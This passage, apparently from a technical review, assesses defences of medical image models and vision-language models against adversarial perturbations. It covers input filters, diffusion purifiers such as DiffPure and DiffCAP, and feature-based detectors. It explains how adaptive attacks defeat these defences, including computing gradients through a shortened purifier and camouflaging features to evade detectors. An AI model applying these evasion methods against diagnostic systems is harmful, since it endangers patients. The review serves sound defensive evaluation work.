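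The results for the weaker attacks help narrow this down. Without defences, ENS never succeeded on more than 6% of images with MONET at any budget, yet it succeeded on 17% to 31% behind the defences. It therefore seems unlikely that the defences were tested with MONET alone, unless they were themselves causing false pneumonia reports. BiomedCLIP at 8/255 is plausible, since no defended figure exceeds its undefended counterpart there. In that case, random resizing cut Medusa's success with LLaVA-Med from 66% to 52%, and ComDefend did nothing against ENS. But PMC-CLIP, or an average over the three retrievers, would also fit, and the defences would then look considerably better.

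The study also doesn't report how the system read the unaltered images after they went through each filter. All 100 X-rays initially produced normal reports, but if ComDefend alone led the system to report pneumonia on ten of them, the attack would account for less of the 57%. This is a realistic worry because the system, using LLaVA-Med, was right on only 78% to 85% of pneumonia cases with no attack and no filter.

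*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of a diffusion-based attack on robot-control models, shows why a baseline is useful. Even under very heavy JPEG compression, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. Clean inputs scored 23% and 14% on the same measure, so ordinary failures explain only a small part of the result. For Medusa, the equivalent baseline would be the rate of false pneumonia reports on clean X-rays passed through each filter.

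Each rate is based on only 100 images, so it has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank random resizing, bit reduction and ComDefend. The evidence is somewhat better for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Attacks had the lowest success rate against DiffPure in five of the table's six rows.

The low success rates for ENS and SVRE are weaker evidence that a defence works. ENS's success rate against MONET with LLaVA-Med fell from 4% to 2% when the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, which suggests that the attack was faulty.

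All of these tests also used attacks meant to produce a false finding on a normal scan, not to hide a real one. A filter that blurs a faint shadow might help an attacker who wants to hide it. Shang and colleagues attacked a second task, the diagnosis of oedema, but they again started from normal scans and report no results for it with a defence in place.

### MedFocusLeak and SPARTA

The filters look more useful in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, although they present their results as evidence that the attack is robust. Their transfer attack, MedFocusLeak, changes only the background of a scan, outside the area that matters for the diagnosis. They tested it on six VLMs with several common filters in place, including Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and ComDefend.

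The measure was the language model's misdirection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is not a success rate. Without a filter, MedFocusLeak scored 0.75 on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 on the medical BioMedLlama-Vision. With filters, it scored about 0.51 and 0.32. The paper emphasises that an older attack, M-Attack, did worse under the same conditions, scoring 0.42 and 0.21. But the filters still cut MedFocusLeak's score by about a third on Qwen2.5-VL and about half on BioMedLlama-Vision.

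The scoring instructions define 0.7 to 0.8 as a successful attack, 0.4 to 0.6 as partial or ambiguous, and 0.2 to 0.3 as no meaningful change to the diagnosis. An average of 0.32 suggests that the filters stopped many of the attacks on the medical model, but a minority could still have succeeded completely. A count of changed diagnoses would show whether any did.

The results for the closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are less useful because in their discussion Ghosh and colleagues emphasise how closely the attacked images still resembled the originals, which does not show whether the filters protected the diagnosis. They did not test random resizing as a filter, but MedFocusLeak would probably have withstood it fairly well, because they computed the attack over random crops and resizings of each image to help it transfer between models.

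*SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) attacked three medical VLMs on four sets of questions about medical images. Its perturbations succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline, and carried over from one question to another. The attack alters the image's frequency components, which JPEG compression rounds, so testing it on compressed images would have been informative, but the abstract reports no test of any defence.

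### A redrawn chest X-ray

The attacks on medical systems discussed so far all change each pixel by a limited amount. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without that limit. A diffusion model redraws the X-ray, and the attacker adjusts the text input that guides it until the target makes an error. The targets were medical image classifiers, not VLMs, and the attacker could compute gradients through them.

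Pal and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen image with a disease above one without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The attack reduced the AUROC of a classifier that looked for many chest diseases at once from 0.799 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Gaussian smoothing raised it to 0.458 and JPEG compression to 0.465, recovering about 4% and 6% of the loss.

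Pal and colleagues suggest that such filters remove fine noise, while a redrawn image contains coherent changes in structure and texture. That is probably part of the explanation, but the filters also did little against ordinary pixel attacks. Under PGD, the standard pixel attack, AUROC was 0.496 with no defence, 0.512 with smoothing and 0.533 with JPEG. Retraining the classifier on attacked images, which is not an external defence, helped more, but AUROC under the diffusion attack reached 0.536 at best, still far below the clean figure.

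Some of the damage may have been impossible for any filter to undo. When a clinician compared the original and redrawn images, the interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of images in a single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test, the setting used for the defence results. In the remaining quarter or so, the redrawing may have changed the visible disease, and removing noise would not restore the original.

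### When the attacker expects the filter

Shang et al. and Ghosh et al. both describe their attacks as robust to defences, and Pal et al. conclude that simple preprocessing is unlikely to be enough. However, all three studies used non-adaptive attacks, in which the researchers computed the attack without the filter and then applied the filter to the finished image. The 52% success rate against random resizing came from an attack that ignored the defence, so it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what an informed attacker could do.

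*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares an attack's success with and without image filters, which the medical studies do not. It introduces SAGA, a transfer attack meant to make a VLM describe a picture as something else, and tests it on 1,000 everyday images with four general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. On average, SAGA succeeded on 49% of images with no filter, 45% with JPEG compression and 41% with blurring.

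The researchers then tuned the attack by computing it over randomly transformed copies of each image, as in the averaging step of an adaptive test. Its success rate rose to 53% against JPEG compression and 51% against blurring, slightly higher than the original attack's rate with no filter. Against DPS, a stronger defence made for VLMs, success rose from 24% to 37%. Even without access to the target models, the attacker needed only limited knowledge of the filter to cancel its benefit.

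The study gives no figure for the tuned attack without a filter, so the tuning may have improved the attack in general, not just against filters. The same tuning did not help M-Attack, which stayed at 38% against JPEG compression and 35% against blurring. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter works.

When the attacker has full access, the results for non-medical classifiers are worse. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by random resizing to zero. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an adaptive attack on bit-depth reduction that succeeded on every handwritten digit tested, even when rounding left only pure black and white. Xu and colleagues had themselves written that robustness against adaptive attackers needed further study. None of the medical studies above repeats these tests on a VLM, but there is no obvious reason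 why the same filters would work better there.

The rounding did make attacks harder, raising the average distortion needed to fool the digit classifier from 1.38 to 3.86, measured as the overall distance between the original and altered images. A larger change is easier for a clinician or a detector to notice. The gain may be smaller on X-rays, for the reason given earlier. Blurring gave no such gain when Carlini and Wagner attacked through it.

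The medical tests support a modest benefit against attackers who reuse ready-made perturbations. MedFocusLeak lost between a third and a half of its effect on two VLMs, and Medusa's success with LLaVA-Med probably fell by between 9 and 55 points, depending on the filter and on the missing details of the test. That may be enough to justify a filter that takes almost no compute, if it preserves the findings in clean scans. A hospital should not assume that the benefit will last once an attacker knows which filter it uses.

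## Purifying the image with a diffusion model

A purifier rebuilds each input image using a model that has learned what images of that kind normally look like, whereas blurring, rounding and compression work the same way whatever the image shows. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, did somewhat better than simple filters against the Medusa attack on medical RAG, but Medusa was not designed to evade it. Attacks designed with DiffPure in mind have removed much of the protection that its developers measured.

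### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. Engineers train it by adding random noise to images in graded amounts and having it estimate what they added. Such models usually generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, a defence that adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier or VLM. DiffPure needs no examples of attacks and no access to the model it protects.

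The first step follows the formula

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where x is the incoming image and the noise is an independent random number for each pixel, with a standard deviation of 1. The setting t*, between 0 and 1, fixes how much noise goes in. As t* rises, α falls from 1 towards 0 and noise replaces more of the image. The diffusion model then works back from t* to 0 in many small steps. DiffPure also adds a little fresh noise at each of these steps, so two passes over the same image give slightly different results.

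Suppose α is 0.9, which is close to its value at t* = 0.1, the setting in the main test by Nie and colleagues. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 is 0.031. Multiplying by √0.9 shrinks it only to 0.030, but the added noise has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.316, about ten times as much. (Diffusion models commonly use a scale from −1 to 1, on which the same perturbation is twice as large and the noise only about five times as much.)

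The denoising step has to remove the perturbation, because the added noise alone doesn't mask it. In the simplified model from the first section, which adds up n weighted pixels, a perturbation aligned with the weights shifts the total by 0.030·w·n, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.316·w·√n. For an image of 896 × 896 pixels, the perturbation's effect is about 85 times as large. Denoising can remove the perturbation because fine, meaningless patterns are rare in the diffusion model's training images.

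*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar, 2023) reports an experiment that fits this account. An attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier that detects cancer in lymph-node slides to 6%. Adding noise alone raised accuracy to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding noise and then removing it raised accuracy to 75%.

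Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first is that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise increases, so enough noise makes them nearly indistinguishable. The second sets an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. That limit equals the size of the perturbation at t* = 0 and rises as t* increases. Neither theorem guarantees that the purified image will be closer to the original than the attacked one was. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, more noise steadily lowered accuracy on clean images, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

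### Faint findings and smooth perturbations

A purifier cannot distinguish faint attack patterns from faint signs of disease. A shadow 8 brightness levels lighter than its surroundings has the same contrast as the perturbation above, 0.031, and the purifier adds the same noise to both. Whether the shadow remains after purification depends largely on its size.

Averaging over k pixels divides random noise by √k. In a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the noise in the average is 0.105, over three times the shadow's remaining contrast of 0.030. At 10 × 10 pixels the two are about equal. At 100 × 100 pixels the noise is only 0.003, so the shadow stands out. Where the noisy image gives little evidence of whether a shadow is present, the diffusion model fills in what was usual in its training data, which on a chest X-ray will often be normal lung.

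Resolution therefore matters too. On a chest X-ray 40 cm wide, a 10 mm nodule is about 22 pixels across if the image is 896 pixels wide, and its contrast is about twice the noise that remains after averaging over the nodule's pixels. If the purifier works at a width of 256 pixels, the nodule is about 6 pixels across and its contrast is well below that noise. These figures are rough, since a real denoiser also uses a shadow's shape and surroundings, but they are a reason to test purifiers separately on small, low-contrast findings.

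The same arithmetic helps an attacker who makes broad, smooth changes. In a fine pattern, neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions and cancel in any local average, so the denoiser is unlikely to rebuild it. A gentle brightening of a 100 × 100 pixel patch survives in the average, and the denoiser may well keep it as part of the anatomy. The low-frequency attack on medical VLMs described in the previous section produces smooth changes like this.

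Work on general image classifiers confirms that purification damages content. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) attributes wrong predictions to adding equal noise everywhere, which harms normal pixels along with the perturbation, and proposes varying the amount across the image. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that denoising gradually loses information and occasionally changes the label. It therefore steers the image away from the classifier's decision boundary. That may suit photographs of cats and dogs, but purification should sometimes leave a borderline scan near the boundary.

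### How better attacks lowered the figures

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure more rigorously than most developers test their defences. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they computed the attack through the purifier and averaged it over 20 random runs. At an attack budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.0% and a robust accuracy of 70.6%, compared with a robust accuracy of 65.2% for the best comparable classifier retrained on attacked images. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 67.8% and a robust accuracy of 40.9%.

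The difficult part of such a test is calculating the gradient. Doing so directly requires storing every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient without storing the steps by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

When they ran the same diffusion model without random noise in the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy was only 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could equally have meant that randomness was weakening the attack used to test it.

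Lee and Kim's new gradient calculation makes the second explanation more plausible. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker builds a shortened purifier, calculates its gradient directly, and uses the resulting adversarial image against the full version. The table shows how much DiffPure's apparent strength depends on the choice of gradient and attack.

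| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient calculated as if the purifier did nothing | 81.5% |
| PGD with the adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with the shortened purifier | 63.6% |
| PGD with the shortened purifier | 46.8% |

Other purifiers lost more. GDMP, a diffusion purifier, fell to 24% from the roughly 75% its developers had reported. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values without a diffusion model, fell from 47% to zero.

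GDMP guides the denoising so that the purified image stays similar to the input, which could help preserve diagnostic detail. But if the input has been attacked, staying close to it also keeps more of the attack. With one measure of similarity, guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. The weak test, which treats the purifier as if it did nothing, gave a robust accuracy of about 75% with or without guidance. A vendor who tuned a purifier for sharp images and ran only that test would see higher clean accuracy and no loss of robustness.

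*DiffAttack* (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and describes an attack designed to overcome all three. *DiffHammer* (2024) found another weakness in the usual tests. Averaging gradients over many random runs can combine directions that work against each other, so its attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. It also accounts for attackers who submit an image repeatedly.

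*DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) challenges the assumption that the diffusion model pulls any input back towards natural images, leaving the attacker to deal only with the classifier. An adaptive attacker calculates the gradient through the diffusion model as well, and can therefore steer the purifier into producing an image the classifier gets wrong, even if the perturbation doesn't survive denoising in its original form. *DiffBreak* also corrects errors in earlier gradient calculations, and concludes that the defence collapses once the test allows for repeated tries.

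### Voting over purified copies

A defender can also take a majority vote over several purified copies of the input. The review *Opportunities and challenges of diffusion models for generative AI* describes this procedure and notes that it still lacks an end-to-end analysis.

With two possible answers and 11 copies, the vote is wrong if at least six copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong vote is

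P = Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies from 11. The earlier example of a 20% error rate per copy gave a wrong vote about 1% of the time. At 40% per copy the vote is wrong about 25% of the time, and at 60% about 75%, which is worse than relying on a single copy.

Lee and Kim's results follow this pattern. At their heavier noise setting, combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by about 8 points but left robust accuracy unchanged. Voting averages out the purifier's errors on clean images because they are partly random, but a successful adaptive attack causes the same error on most runs. *DiffBreak* reports somewhat better results for voting, which restores part of the protection against standard attacks. However, a second attack that makes more systematic changes to the image defeats voting too.

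A report-writing VLM complicates voting, because 11 purified X-rays could produce 11 differently worded reports. The system would first have to extract the relevant finding from each report, and an error in that step could affect every vote.

### What defenders can still claim

A robust accuracy of 47% is poor for a safety system but far better than the near-zero accuracy to which attacks at this budget normally reduce an unprotected classifier. The attacker also needs the purifier's design, a good copy of it and considerable computing power. Defenders can reasonably say that purification makes attacks harder, but they can't rely on this lasting, for the reasons given in the section on adaptive tests.

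After breaking DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed a version that purifies each image eight times, lightly at first and more heavily later, and combines ten such runs. Under their own attack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, at the same clean accuracy. The best retrained classifier of the same size reached 66.0%. On ImageNet, the new version did slightly better than the retrained models, at 42.2% against 39.1%. It needs much more computation than a single purification pass. The CIFAR-10 version takes 4,700 denoising steps per image, while one pass at t* = 0.1 takes 100.

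*Divide and Conquer* reports substantially better results than most earlier purifiers and retrained models on three datasets. It also shortens the resampling to a single step, partly to make strong adaptive testing practical. This is useful because a purifier that outsiders can test with little computation is easier to trust than one protected mainly by the amount of computation testing requires.

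Placing a purifier in front of a retrained classifier can make it less robust. Nie and colleagues found that adding DiffPure improved robustness, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used the stronger gradients. One retrained classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.0% alone and 58.2% behind a purifier, and heavier purification lowered it to 53.0%. A hospital that already has a hardened model should test the combination before deploying it.

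### Three purifiers for vision-language models

The tests above used image classifiers. Developers have since adapted purification to VLMs, but the three methods below have results only on non-medical images.

DiffCAP adjusts the amount of noise it adds to each image. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that an attacked image's numerical features are unstable at first and settle as noise increases. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps and compares the features after each step with those from the step before. Once their similarity reaches a threshold, 0.96 by default, it stops adding noise and denoises the image. The method sets this threshold using about 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. Most images need about a third of the noise that DiffPure would add.

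*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean images so that it learns to remove the adversarial changes. A separate language model adds a protective phrase to the user's question. Neither part needs access to the protected VLM's parameters.

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* relies on the VLM's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer, rather than on a diffusion model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) noticed that adding random noise to an attacked image moves its attention pattern closer to that of the clean image, even though the answer usually stays wrong. F3 uses the noisy copy's attention as a target and changes the input's pixels to bring its attention closer to that target. The result looks noisier than the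 attacked image but often leads to a better answer. Because F3 needs the VLM's attention and gradients, a hospital can't use it with a closed commercial model.

The table gives one typical result for each method. The scores are not comparable between rows, because the models, questions and attacks differ.

| | DiffCAP | CoDefend | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | LLaVA-1.5 7B | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP 7B |
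| Clean images, without and with defence | 74.5% and 70.3% of answers correct | Caption similarity score 93.1 and 87.8 | Answer score 76.0 and 63.3 |
| Attacked images, without and with defence | 0% and 68.5% correct | 31% and 66% correct | Answer score 24.9 and 54.7 |
| Running time | 1.1 seconds per image, against 2.3 for DiffPure | No figure given | About 4 times normal inference, against about 50 for DiffPure |
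| Adaptive attack | Yes, with an approximate gradient | None | Yes, on other VLMs |

DiffCAP has the best results, but it lowers performance on clean images more when the task requires more detail. On questions about ordinary photographs, clean performance fell by about 4 points. On questions that require reading text in a photograph, LLaVA's clean accuracy fell from 37.1% to 28.3% with DiffCAP and to 20.9% with DiffPure. Caption scores on one dataset rose slightly with DiffCAP, since a caption needs only a scene's main content. Finding a hairline fracture probably depends on fine detail, as reading text does.

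Fu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on DiffCAP, at 8/255 on 100 images per dataset. LLaVA still answered 65% to 67% of the questions about ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 70% on clean images with the defence in place. However, the attack calculated its gradient as if the purifier did nothing. An attack using the same shortcut left DiffPure with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a better attack reduced this to 47%. In several of the DiffCAP tests, averaging over random runs made the attack less effective, which may be chance but is also a warning sign in an adaptive test. Fu and colleagues credit the image-specific stopping rule for the result, but that rule also makes the gradient harder to calculate, so the test can't show whether DiffCAP is robust or the attack was too weak.

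The DiffCAP paper also uses a result from certified smoothing to prove that adding enough noise restores an attacked image's original label. But DiffCAP typically stops adding noise at a low level, where that guarantee would cover only perturbations several times smaller than those in the paper's tests.

CoDefend reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from between 74% and 100% to zero, but DiffPure did the same in every one of those tests, so they provide little evidence that CoDefend is better. Stopping a targeted attack also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Under one attack absent from CoDefend's training, BLIP-2 never produced the attacker's chosen caption, but it answered only 41% of questions correctly, up from 37% with no defence. For a hospital, a report that avoids the attacker's chosen diagnosis but gives another wrong one is still a failure. The tests on attacks included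 in CoDefend's training were also small, judging by the published percentages, which fit sets of only 18 to 32 images.

F3's adaptive result looks more encouraging. Against an attack at 8/255 that accounted for randomness, LLaVA scored 60.2 with F3, compared with 43.1 with random resizing and 33.0 with JPEG compression. Its score on clean images without any defence was 76.2. But F3 uses only the sign of some gradient values to set the direction of each pixel change, so an attack that replaced this step with a smooth approximation would be a better test. F3 also lowered the score on clean images by almost 13 points at its strongest setting, a loss that is hard to accept in medicine. The gentlest setting that Zhang and colleagues list still lowered it by 8 points, and raised the score on attacked images only to 36.

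### Tests on medical images

Ankile and colleagues built their purifier for medical images. They trained a diffusion model from scratch on about 30,000 images of lymph-node tissue, which took a couple of hours on one graphics processor, and placed it in front of a standard image classifier with no language component. On 1,000 test images at an attack budget of 2/255, the purifier raised accuracy under attack from 6% to 75%, while clean accuracy stayed close to the original 87%. A classifier retrained on attacked images reached 57% under attack and 70% on clean images. The purifier needed only 40 denoising steps, fewer than in earlier work, but the paper doesn't report how many seconds they take.

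The paper calls its attack adaptive, but the attack's formula includes only the classifier's loss, not the purifier, so the 75% is best read as a non-adaptive result. The attack's budget is also a quarter of the one in the CIFAR-10 tests. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that purification destroyed some detail in their example slide. Lost detail matters in this dataset because a single cancerous pixel in the central 32 × 32 area makes an image positive. Overall accuracy could stay close to the original even if accuracy fell on the slides with the smallest deposits.

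CLIPure purifies the numerical summary that CLIP makes of an image rather than the pixels. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested it on versions of CLIP that several simulated hospitals had trained jointly without sharing images. They used the same attacks as on the undefended models, so the test was non-adaptive. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the study's medium strength for the version with the best results on clean images.

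| Images | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs on CT | 90.1% | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Bowel tissue slides | 84.7% | 20.3% | 24.6% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On these figures, CLIPure did almost nothing to stop the attacks and took about 1.8 times as long as the undefended model, though Fime and colleagues conclude that it mitigates them. Accuracy improved more for some of their other models. In one, accuracy on attacked organ images rose from almost zero to 34%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 85% to 93%. If that rate covers only the images the model first read correctly, as the other figures suggest, then most of the new correct answers came from images it had originally misread, and CLIPure was changing the model's answers without restoring the original ones.

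The same study tested test-time counterattack, a method related to F3 that adds its own perturbation to push the image's features away from where the attack left them. On the organ images in the table, it reduced accuracy under attack from 64% to 20%. On kidney cells, it raised accuracy under attack from near zero to exactly 32.07% for every attack at every strength. Such a constant score suggests the model was giving every image the same answer, which would make the output useless.

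Even if CLIPure protected classifiers better, that protection would not carry over to a model that writes reports. In tests by Fu and colleagues, CLIPure restored CLIP's accuracy on one set of photographs from zero to 80%, but left LLaVA's caption scores almost as low as with no defence. They suggest this is because CLIPure cleans only the single summary of the image that a classifier uses, while a model that writes text also uses many separate pieces of the image.

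Pixel purifiers such as DiffPure and DiffCAP avoid that problem but depend on suitable training images. Zhang and colleagues warn that a diffusion model trained on one kind of picture can distort another, and that its fixed output size is poorly suited to modern VLMs. DiffCAP handled handwritten digits and sketches, and its developers suggest using medical images, where available, to reset its threshold. But a diffusion model trained on photographs would still not have learned what a small lung nodule looks like.

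The percentages measured on CIFAR-10 or holiday photographs should not be used to predict results on chest X-rays, which could be better or worse. The way the defence fails is more likely to carry over, because the argument about steering the purifier does not depend on what the image shows. A hospital or vendor could check this with the MedGemma test suggested earlier, using a purifier trained on the relevant type of scan and an attack computed through a shortened copy of that purifier. The test would need much more computation than one on CIFAR-10, since an 896 × 896 image has 784 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph, but a well-funded attacker could run the same computation.

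## Detecting and rejecting altered images

A detector either passes an image to the model unchanged or stops it, so unlike a purifier it cannot erase a small lesion. Staff must then handle the stopped images, for example by fetching a fresh copy from the scanner or reading the scan without an AI draft. When Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors built for photographs in 2017, the detectors mostly failed. Detectors did far better in the first tests on medical images, but the attackers in those tests did not try to avoid detection.

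### What detectors measure

Most detectors examine a network's features, the numbers its intermediate layers compute from the image. They often use the penultimate layer, the one just before the output layer. The designer records the features of many clean images, then scores each new image by how much its features differ from those.

Kernel density measures how crowded the image's neighbourhood is:

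KD(x) = average over x′ of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

Here z(x) is the image's list of features, x′ ranges over the clean training images in the class the network predicted, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. If σ is 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes 0.0001. A low average suggests that the image may have been altered.

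Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from their average, allowing for the way features normally vary together:

M(x) = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features and μ is its average over clean images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how closely features rise and fall together. (Strictly, this formula gives the squared distance, which detectors commonly use as it is.)

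Real features rarely have such a clear meaning, but suppose one measured the width of the heart and another the width of the chest, each scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Larger people tend to have wider hearts and wider chests, so suppose the correlation is 0.9. An image at (2, 2), with a wide heart in a wide chest, has M = 4.2, while an image at (2, −2), with a wide heart in a narrow chest, has M = 80. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but M is much larger for the second because it breaks the usual pattern.

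Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image:

LID(x) = −[(1/n) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₙ)]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of n neighbours. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7. Four at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5. The second pattern is typical of a point outside a cluster, because all the members of the cluster are about equally far away.

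A fourth approach is to train a classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM) or a small neural network, on the features of clean and attacked images. Its success can depend on which attacks the designer trained it on. The same is often true of Mahalanobis and LID detectors. Yao and colleagues, for instance, computed both measures at every layer and trained a simple classifier to combine the results.

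### AUC and the detection rate

Detectors are usually judged by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the study of redrawn X-rays, but written as a percentage. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50.

AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at 10% false alarms, which is the share of altered images the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 10% of clean images. A detector that flagged 10% of all images at random would catch 10% of the altered ones.

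A detector with a good AUC can still miss every altered image at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose every altered image scores higher than 85% of clean images and lower than the other 15%. The AUC is 85%, but a threshold that flags only 10% of clean images is above every altered image's score, so the detector catches none of them.

### Near-perfect detection of simple attacks

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. With perturbations limited to 1/255, the three multi-step attacks reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three tasks. But the attacked images were easy to detect. A detector based on kernel density had an AUC above 99% against every attack, and a classifier trained on penultimate-layer features scored above 98%. Detection using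 local intrinsic dimensionality was less consistent, with scores from 65% to almost 100%. Ma and colleagues report that detectors of this kind often scored below 80% on everyday photographs against some of the same attacks.

Even a slight distortion of a medical image may stand out because medical classifiers learn fairly simple features that respond to a small part of the image, while an attack spreads activity into regions unrelated to the diagnosis. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance detected attacks on malaria images better than local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) did.

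In the study by Ma and colleagues, a detector trained on one attack recognised the others with an AUC of 100. This suggests that it would also recognise new attacks, but the training and test sets used the same underlying images, so the result does not show how the detector would perform on new patients. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, and Ma and colleagues suggested that future attacks might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones.

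### Why the altered images stood out

Yao and colleagues explained the near-perfect detection with a short calculation. A two-class network computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of its penultimate features zᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities p₀ and p₁, which add up to 1. Suppose the image belongs to class 0, normal, and the attacker wants class 1, pneumonia. The attacker's loss is −ln p₁. Its gradient is p₀ with respect to the class 0 score and p₁ − 1 with respect to the class 1 score. Each feature affects the two scores through its weights wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁, so its gradient is

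∂L/∂zᵢ = p₀·wᵢ₀ + (p₁ − 1)·wᵢ₁ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

The factor 1 − p₁ is always positive and the weights do not change during an attack, so the gradient on each feature keeps the same sign at every step. Because the attacker is lowering the loss, each feature moves in the direction of wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀.

In a network with two features, A and B, where w₁ − w₀ is 2 for A and −1 for B, the pneumonia score exceeds the normal score by 2A − B. A normal X-ray with A = 1 and B = 4 has a difference of −2, so p₁ is 12%. The gradients are −1.76 on A and +0.88 on B, so the attack raises A and lowers B. By the time p₁ reaches 90%, the gradients have shrunk to −0.2 and +0.1, but their signs are the same and the gradient on A is still twice as large as the one on B.

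If the attack continues until A = 5 and B = 2, p₁ is 99.97%. Suppose that genuine pneumonia images cluster around A = 3 and B = 3, and that each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacked image is four standard deviations from the mean on A and two on B, so M = 4² + 2² = 20. The average M for genuine pneumonia images is 2.

The image becomes an outlier because the loss never quite reaches zero, so an attack with steps left keeps pushing the features after the diagnosis has changed. A fixed direction alone would not be enough. The attacker can change features only by changing pixels, so real features follow the calculated direction only approximately. Yao and colleagues measured this movement and found similar directions across successive steps and different attacks. In networks with more than two classes, the direction is fixed only for features that count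 more towards the attacker's chosen class than towards any other.

The calculation also applies to ordinary photographs, so it does not explain why medical attacks are easier to detect. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the work, investigates the difference with a stress test. The test changed images by up to 1/256 solely to raise the features in a given layer. Pixel changes of this size moved the medical features much further. In one deep layer of a classifier for fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, the average feature value rose from 0.375 to 2.048, while in the same layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier it rose only from 0.190 to 0.264.

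### Hiding the altered image among normal ones

An attacker can also use this sensitivity to keep features within the normal range. Yao and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that penalises features unlike those of clean images in the target class. In the two-feature example, such an attack might end at A = 3.2 and B = 2.9. The network would still report pneumonia, with a probability of 97%, but M would be only 0.2, so the altered image's features would be more typical of pneumonia than those of most genuine cases.

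The researchers tested this on classifiers for fundus photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT, again with changes of at most 1/256. The table shows the results for PGD. Each entry gives the AUC without and with hiding, then, in brackets, the detection rate with hiding at a 10% false-alarm rate. Bayesian uncertainty, another detector, measures how much the classifier's output varies when some features are randomly switched off.

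| Detector | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
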